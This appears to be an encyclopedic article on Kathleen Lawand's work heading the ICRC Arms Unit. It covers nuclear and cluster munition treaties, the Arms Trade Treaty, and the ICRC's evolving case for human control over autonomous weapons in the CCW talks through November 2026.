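Lawand explained the ICRC's case for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in a December 2018 interview with Pressenza, a news agency. She began with Hiroshima, where the bomb killed 270 of the city's 300 doctors and all but about 100 of its 1,700 nurses. An ICRC study in 2009 had found that no country or international system could give adequate help after a nuclear attack. She concluded that, since nobody could treat the victims, the only adequate response was to prohibit and eliminate the weapons.

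Defenders of nuclear deterrence can accept all this evidence and reply that fear of such a catastrophe prevents it. Lawand answered that the new treaty strengthens the stigma against nuclear weapons and gives other states another reason not to seek them. She also presented it as a concrete step towards the disarmament promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though she admitted there had been very little progress under that treaty. No nuclear-armed state took part in the 2017 negotiations, so any effect on existing arsenals has to come through political pressure. The ICRC began calling for a ban in April 2010, before she headed the unit and led its team at the negotiations.

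Her work on explosive weapons in populated areas concerned ordinary bombs, rockets and artillery. An army may lawfully fire a heavy artillery barrage at troops in open country, but in a town the same barrage can destroy the surrounding homes. In a 2016 ICRC interview, *Explosive weapons in populated areas*, Lawand said that forces fighting in such places need to adapt their choice of weapons and tactics to comply with the law. The 2022 declaration on the subject, adopted after her term, is not legally binding. It commits the states that endorsed it to restrict or refrain from using explosive weapons in populated areas "as appropriate" when they expect harm to civilians, which leaves much to each government's judgment.

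### The arms trade and cluster treaties in 2025 and 2026

The ATT had 118 parties in August 2026, with Ecuador and Vanuatu the newest. The United States is not a party. It co-sponsored the resolution that adopted the treaty and later signed the treaty, but told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to join.

If the ICRC is right, membership of the Arms Trade Treaty has grown faster than compliance. In *Arms Trade Treaty must be translated into action*, a speech to the parties' annual conference, Lauber (2026) described a "significant gap" between the treaty's promise and its implementation. He said that governments were still approving transfers that ran counter to its humanitarian purpose, while the number of armed conflicts had doubled in 15 years to more than 130. Al Defaiya's *ICRC Sounds Alarm on Arms Trade* (2015) reported that the ICRC's president had complained of a similar gap in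 August 2015, eight months after the treaty entered into force.

Lauber did not name any exporters or sales. This is normal for an organisation that has to work with all sides, but it makes his claim hard to check. The treaty is little help, because each exporter assesses its own sales and no international body can overrule it.

The CCM has had more measurable results. By September 2025, 42 parties had destroyed all their declared stocks, which totalled nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions containing 180 million submunitions, according to *Maintaining and strengthening IHL is a collective responsibility of all states* (Carbonnier, 2025). The convention then had 111 parties, but only three states had joined since 2020, and states outside the treaty were still producing and using cluster munitions.

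In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the CCM, citing the military threat from Russia. The ICRC called the withdrawal "unprecedented" and warned that it weakened vital protections for civilians. Carbonnier objected to the idea that states can adopt humanitarian treaties in quiet times and abandon them when they feel threatened, since these treaties exist for wartime. The drafters of the CCM had partly foreseen this problem. A party can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. This rule did not apply to Lithuania, which was at peace.

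## How autonomous weapons came to the Arms Unit, and what Lawand said about them

When Lawand took charge of the Arms Unit in 2012, the ICRC had only just begun to speak publicly about autonomous weapons. It had first raised them in a 2011 report on the challenges facing humanitarian law, asking states to consider the legal, ethical and societal issues before they developed or deployed them. In 2013 it was still working out its own position, according to Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC on new technologies and warfare*. That April it sent an observer to London for the first conference of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations seeking a ban.

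Governments took up autonomous weapons in November 2013, at the annual meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons through separate protocols. France chaired the meeting and proposed a mandate to "discuss questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported at the time. Stop Killer Robots demanded a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban in its *Statement to the CCW annual meeting, 14-15 November* (2013), but also supported the mandate. The parties adopted the mandate, which committed them to four days of talks in May 2014 but not to any particular result.

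### The expert meeting of March 2014

The ICRC held its own meeting first, from 26 to 28 March 2014. It brought together government experts from 21 states, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Britain, and 13 independent experts, including roboticists, lawyers and ethicists. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it, so the ICRC's summary (2014) rarely links an argument to a government.

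According to the agenda in the ICRC's full report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), Lawand chaired two of the five sessions, one on existing and new weapons and the other on public conscience and human oversight.

For the meeting, the ICRC defined autonomous weapon systems as weapons that act independently in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. This definition includes a fairly simple gun that picks its own targets, but not a drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself if a person chooses what it hits.

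This brought weapons already in service into the debate. The Phalanx, a 20 mm gun mounted on warships, detects, tracks and attacks targets such as incoming missiles. Israel's Iron Dome selects incoming rockets and fires interceptors at them. The Harpy, a flying munition, searches for radar emissions and dives on their source. The ICRC also listed a South Korean sentry gun, the SGR-A1, which apparently has one mode that requires an operator's permission to fire and another that does not.

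Under the Pentagon's 2012 policy, a munition that flies to a chosen area and then searches for a pre-programmed type of target, such as tanks, is only "semi-autonomous". The ICRC's background paper, by contrast, included such munitions among weapons with some autonomy in selecting targets.

The ICRC later explained in *Autonomous weapons* (2016) that a broad definition allows states to learn from existing systems. In 2014 most of these systems defended a fixed site or a ship, attacked objects rather than people, and operated in simple surroundings. States could ask which of those restrictions made the weapons acceptable. The definition would be an awkward basis for a ban, however, because few navies would give up the guns that protect their ships from missiles. The ICRC used it to set the scope of discussion and did not propose to prohibit everything it covered.

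### Six questions for governments

The CCW meeting opened on 13 May 2014. A post that the ICRC published the day before named Lawand as the person who would present the March findings and the main questions for states. The text of the speech, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), does not name its speaker. It put six questions to governments:

1. Which weapons should the talks cover? The ICRC wanted to include any weapon that independently selects and attacks targets, even one built with current technology, but to leave out remotely controlled weapons.
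2. What is "meaningful human control"? States had to decide whether every situation calls for the same level of control, and how to put the idea into practice.
3. What can they learn from existing weapons? The ICRC suggested that states share their legal reviews of weapons with autonomous critical functions.
4. What does increasing autonomy mean for compliance with humanitarian law? A weapon with more freedom may be less predictable, and therefore harder to test.
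5. Are these weapons necessary? If soldiers can do the same job by remote control, they may not need autonomy in the critical functions.
6. Are the weapons ethically acceptable under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience?

Human control became the central question in the talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* called it the main point of common ground at the May meeting. In April 2015, Human Rights Watch (2015) reported that nearly two-thirds of government statements cited the need for meaningful human control, while only a handful of states wanted a ban.

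Part of the phrase's appeal was that nobody had defined it, so governments that disagreed about what it meant could all endorse it without changing anything they did. For example, if an officer switches on a ship's defensive gun and has three seconds to stop it before it fires, one government may call that control, while another may insist that a person approve each target.

Lawand also doubted that machines could apply the law. She said in the ICRC post that getting a weapon to tell civilians from combatants in the heat of battle, or to cancel a disproportionate attack, was a "monumental programming challenge that may well prove impossible to achieve". The March summary described existing robots as incapable of complex reasoning and poor at perceiving their surroundings, and described software that could make the necessary judgements as unlikely in the foreseeable future.

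That description is now out of date. AI systems in 2026 prove mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades and complete programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so it is no longer safe to argue for limits on autonomous weapons on the ground that machines cannot reason. These abilities do not establish that a weapon can judge proportionality in a crowded street, where the answer depends on the commander's aims and on people whom sensors may not have detected.

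The weapons have changed too, though it is harder to say how much. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls them "already a reality", and a year earlier the ICRC (2025) wrote that they were increasingly used on the battlefield. Yet the Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reported in August that neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed battlefield use. The most likely explanation is that the news agency meant a narrower class of weapon than the ICRC, whose definition includes missile defences. Activists say that armed drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts, but not yet on a large scale.

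### The London keynote

In April 2016, a week after the third CCW meeting, Lawand gave the keynote speech at the yearly gathering of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, held at Goldsmiths in London. The hosts were founding members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The ICRC's article *Autonomous weapons systems* gives the fullest published account of the speech and quotes her at some length.

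She told them that the central issue "remains the potential absence of human control" over identifying and attacking targets, including people. She also spoke of a "deep discomfort" with letting machines make life-and-death decisions with little or no human involvement. Both remarks were standard ICRC language by then, whoever first wrote it. The ICRC had quoted her saying almost exactly the same things two years earlier, and the 2014 speech to governments contained similar phrases.

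Lawand presented human control as something states already largely agreed on, though for different reasons. Lawyers want someone who can apply the law, commanders want weapons that do what the plan requires, and many people object on moral grounds to a machine deciding who dies. Governments could therefore work towards limits without first agreeing on which reason mattered most.

Lawand praised the campaign as very effective in raising awareness, but the ICRC was not calling for a ban or a moratorium "at this time". It wanted states to be more open about their new weapons technologies, and in particular to share what they had learned from weapons that already had autonomy in their critical functions.

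The request was modest but necessary. While preparing for the 2014 meeting, the ICRC had found little public information about how much autonomy existing weapons used in selecting and attacking targets. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a ship's gun is safe because its software is good or because its crew only switches it on far from other traffic. Campaigners still had reason to be impatient, because governments have little incentive to reveal how their weapons work, and armies could go on buying them in the meantime.

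Lawand also told her British hosts that their country's doctrine was that forces should never use fully autonomous weapons and that people should always have some part in the decisions. She called Britain a key voice in promoting the legal review of new weapons, a duty she considered "under-implemented" elsewhere. She did not define human control in the speech or list weapons to rule out.

### The case for a ban and the case for existing law

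The campaigners' best argument was that a ban is easiest to agree before armies depend on a weapon. Goose (2015), in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, pointed out that the parties to the CCW had already banned blinding laser weapons pre-emptively in 1995, despite strong initial opposition.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because a blinding laser is a particular kind of device, whereas autonomy is a way of operating that engineers can add to many weapons. The ICRC (2021) observed that a remotely controlled system may need only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine to start applying force by itself. Some autonomous weapons had also been in service for years, so a ban on all of them could not be entirely pre-emptive. The laser precedent is a much better fit for autonomous weapons that target people, since in 2021 the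 ICRC knew of none in use apart from landmines.

Campaigners also warned that nobody might be held accountable for an unlawful killing. Docherty (2014), in *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Informal Meeting of Experts*, accepted that a court could presumably convict someone who deliberately used such a weapon to commit a crime. It would be harder to convict anyone for an unexpected attack on civilians if neither the programmer nor the commander had the knowledge or intent that a war crime requires. Participants at the ICRC's March meeting noted that the state would still be responsible, and that the manufacturer might be liable. Those remedies may compensate victims, but they would not punish the individuals who sent the weapon.

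Some participants in March 2014, however, thought existing law was sufficient. It already applies to every weapon, and an army may not use a weapon that it cannot use lawfully. Autonomous weapons can comply with it when they perform simple tasks in predictable places, as some missile defences do. A new treaty might then ban useful weapons without protecting civilians any more than existing law does.

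Boillot (2014), in *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014*, answered that human control is implicit in existing law, but no rule explicitly requires it. Others doubted that armies would keep these weapons within narrow limits, since a munition that is safe over an empty sea can also be used over a port. Their argument is stronger, because existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks but lets each government decide, usually in private, how much human control it needs to avoid them.

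Supporters of autonomous weapons sometimes add that machines could follow the law better than frightened or exhausted soldiers. The ICRC replied in 2021 that people fight the war and bear the legal duties in both cases, so the proper comparison is between people who choose specific targets and people who launch a weapon without knowing exactly what it will strike. It concluded that the second method always makes the effects of an attack harder to anticipate. The ICRC is right about who has the duties, but its conclusion is too sweeping, because a crew with only seconds to stop a missile may have no better way to choose the target than to let the gun do it.

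### From questions to limits, 2016 to 2019

The ICRC had urged states since 2015 to agree on limits, but had said little about what those limits should be. In April 2016, after a second expert meeting with 20 states, it proposed human control as the framework for the CCW talks and asked governments to decide where the limits should lie. It left open whether control during a weapon's design and launch can make up for little or no control when the weapon attacks.

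States replaced their informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. In its statement to the group, *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the ICRC went further than before. It said that people have the legal duties in an attack and cannot transfer them to a machine or a computer program, so they must keep a minimum level of control. The ICRC broke this control down into predictability, supervision with the ability to intervene, and restrictions on tasks, targets, place, time and movement.

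This argument has held up better than the doubts about programming. It would apply even to a weapon with excellent judgement, because the user would still need to know enough about the attack beforehand to be accountable for it.

In 2018 the ICRC began to say which weapons might fail the test. In *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems*, it told the experts that any weapon beyond human control would be "unlawful by its very nature" and that ethical concerns might rule out weapons that target people. That November, in the news release *Autonomous weapons*, Lawand said, "Humans cannot delegate the decision to use force and violence to machines." This was firmer than her remarks in London, where she had reported a sense of discomfort. In the same release, the ICRC called for "strong, practical and future-proof limits".

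By November 2019 the ICRC was clear that states needed to limit both the types of autonomous weapons and the situations in which forces use them. In *States must address concerns raised by autonomous weapons* (2019), it still phrased the hardest points as questions, such as whether weapons designed to use force against people were acceptable at all, and it left states to choose between policies, standards and new binding rules. Governments had by then agreed on eleven guiding principles, but these did not settle how much control was enough.

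### The position of May 2021

On 12 May 2021, after Lawand had left the unit, the ICRC asked states to adopt a treaty or other binding rules on autonomous weapons, with two bans and a set of restrictions.

| Issue | ICRC statements, 2016–2019 | Position of May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the limits | Policies, standards or binding rules | New binding rules, which other measures can supplement |
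| Weapons that target people | Ethics might rule them out | Ban |
| Unpredictable weapons | Serious legal concerns | Ban, if users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain the effects |
| Other autonomous weapons | Kinds of limit for states to consider | Binding limits on targets, area, duration, scale and situations, plus human supervision |
| Ban on all autonomous weapons | Not requested | Not requested |

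The ICRC kept much the same definition of an autonomous weapon and most of its reasoning, but it now asked for legal rules and named the weapons it wanted to prohibit.

It based the ban on targeting people partly on ethics and partly on the difficulty of describing a lawful human target to a sensor. A military radar remains a military objective from hour to hour, but a person's status can change quickly. Soldiers become protected when they surrender or are wounded and out of the fight, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. If armed men dropped their rifles ten minutes after a commander launched a weapon against them, the weapon would have to detect the change.

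Yet the ICRC's rule would not ban an autonomous weapon that attacks tanks, although tanks have crews and crews can also surrender. The ICRC acknowledged that any autonomous weapon that endangers people raises ethical concerns, but said these were most acute when people are the direct target. The distinction is practical, since tanks are easier to identify than fighters and the Pentagon's 2012 policy had already made a similar one. That policy let supervised autonomous weapons attack crewed vehicles but not select people as targets.

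Much of the preparation took place while Lawand headed the unit. The position drew on a June 2020 report about human control that Neil Davison, a scientific adviser in her unit, wrote with Vincent Boulanin and two other colleagues. The 2021 text also cites a 2017 chapter by Lawand and Isabel Robinson, but only on the ICRC's role in developing weapons treaties, and it does not credit her with the two bans.

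### The talks from 2021 to November 2026

At the CCW review conference in December 2021, states agreed to keep meeting without a specific goal, although 68 of them had called for new law. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, called the conference's result "shockingly short" of what was needed.

The Group of Governmental Experts nevertheless produced a draft, called the "rolling text". ThePrint reported in March 2026 that it would require "context appropriate human judgment and control" over autonomous weapons. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

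The ICRC supported the draft, but in an August 2026 working paper it asked states to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature (ICRC, 2026). Both were central to its 2021 position but were still missing from the draft, which was the text most likely to become a treaty.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations at the next review conference, in Geneva in November 2026. The parties did not accept this. On 21 November they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not commit to binding rules. Activists accused Russia, the United States and others of blocking stronger language.

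Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair. Governments had discussed these weapons for 13 years and now have a deadline for producing a text, but a state that opposes a treaty can still block one in 2028.

The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. In *ICRC president*, a statement to the UN Security Council on 24 November, Spoljaric (2026) said that no weapon, technology or method of war should put fighting beyond human control.
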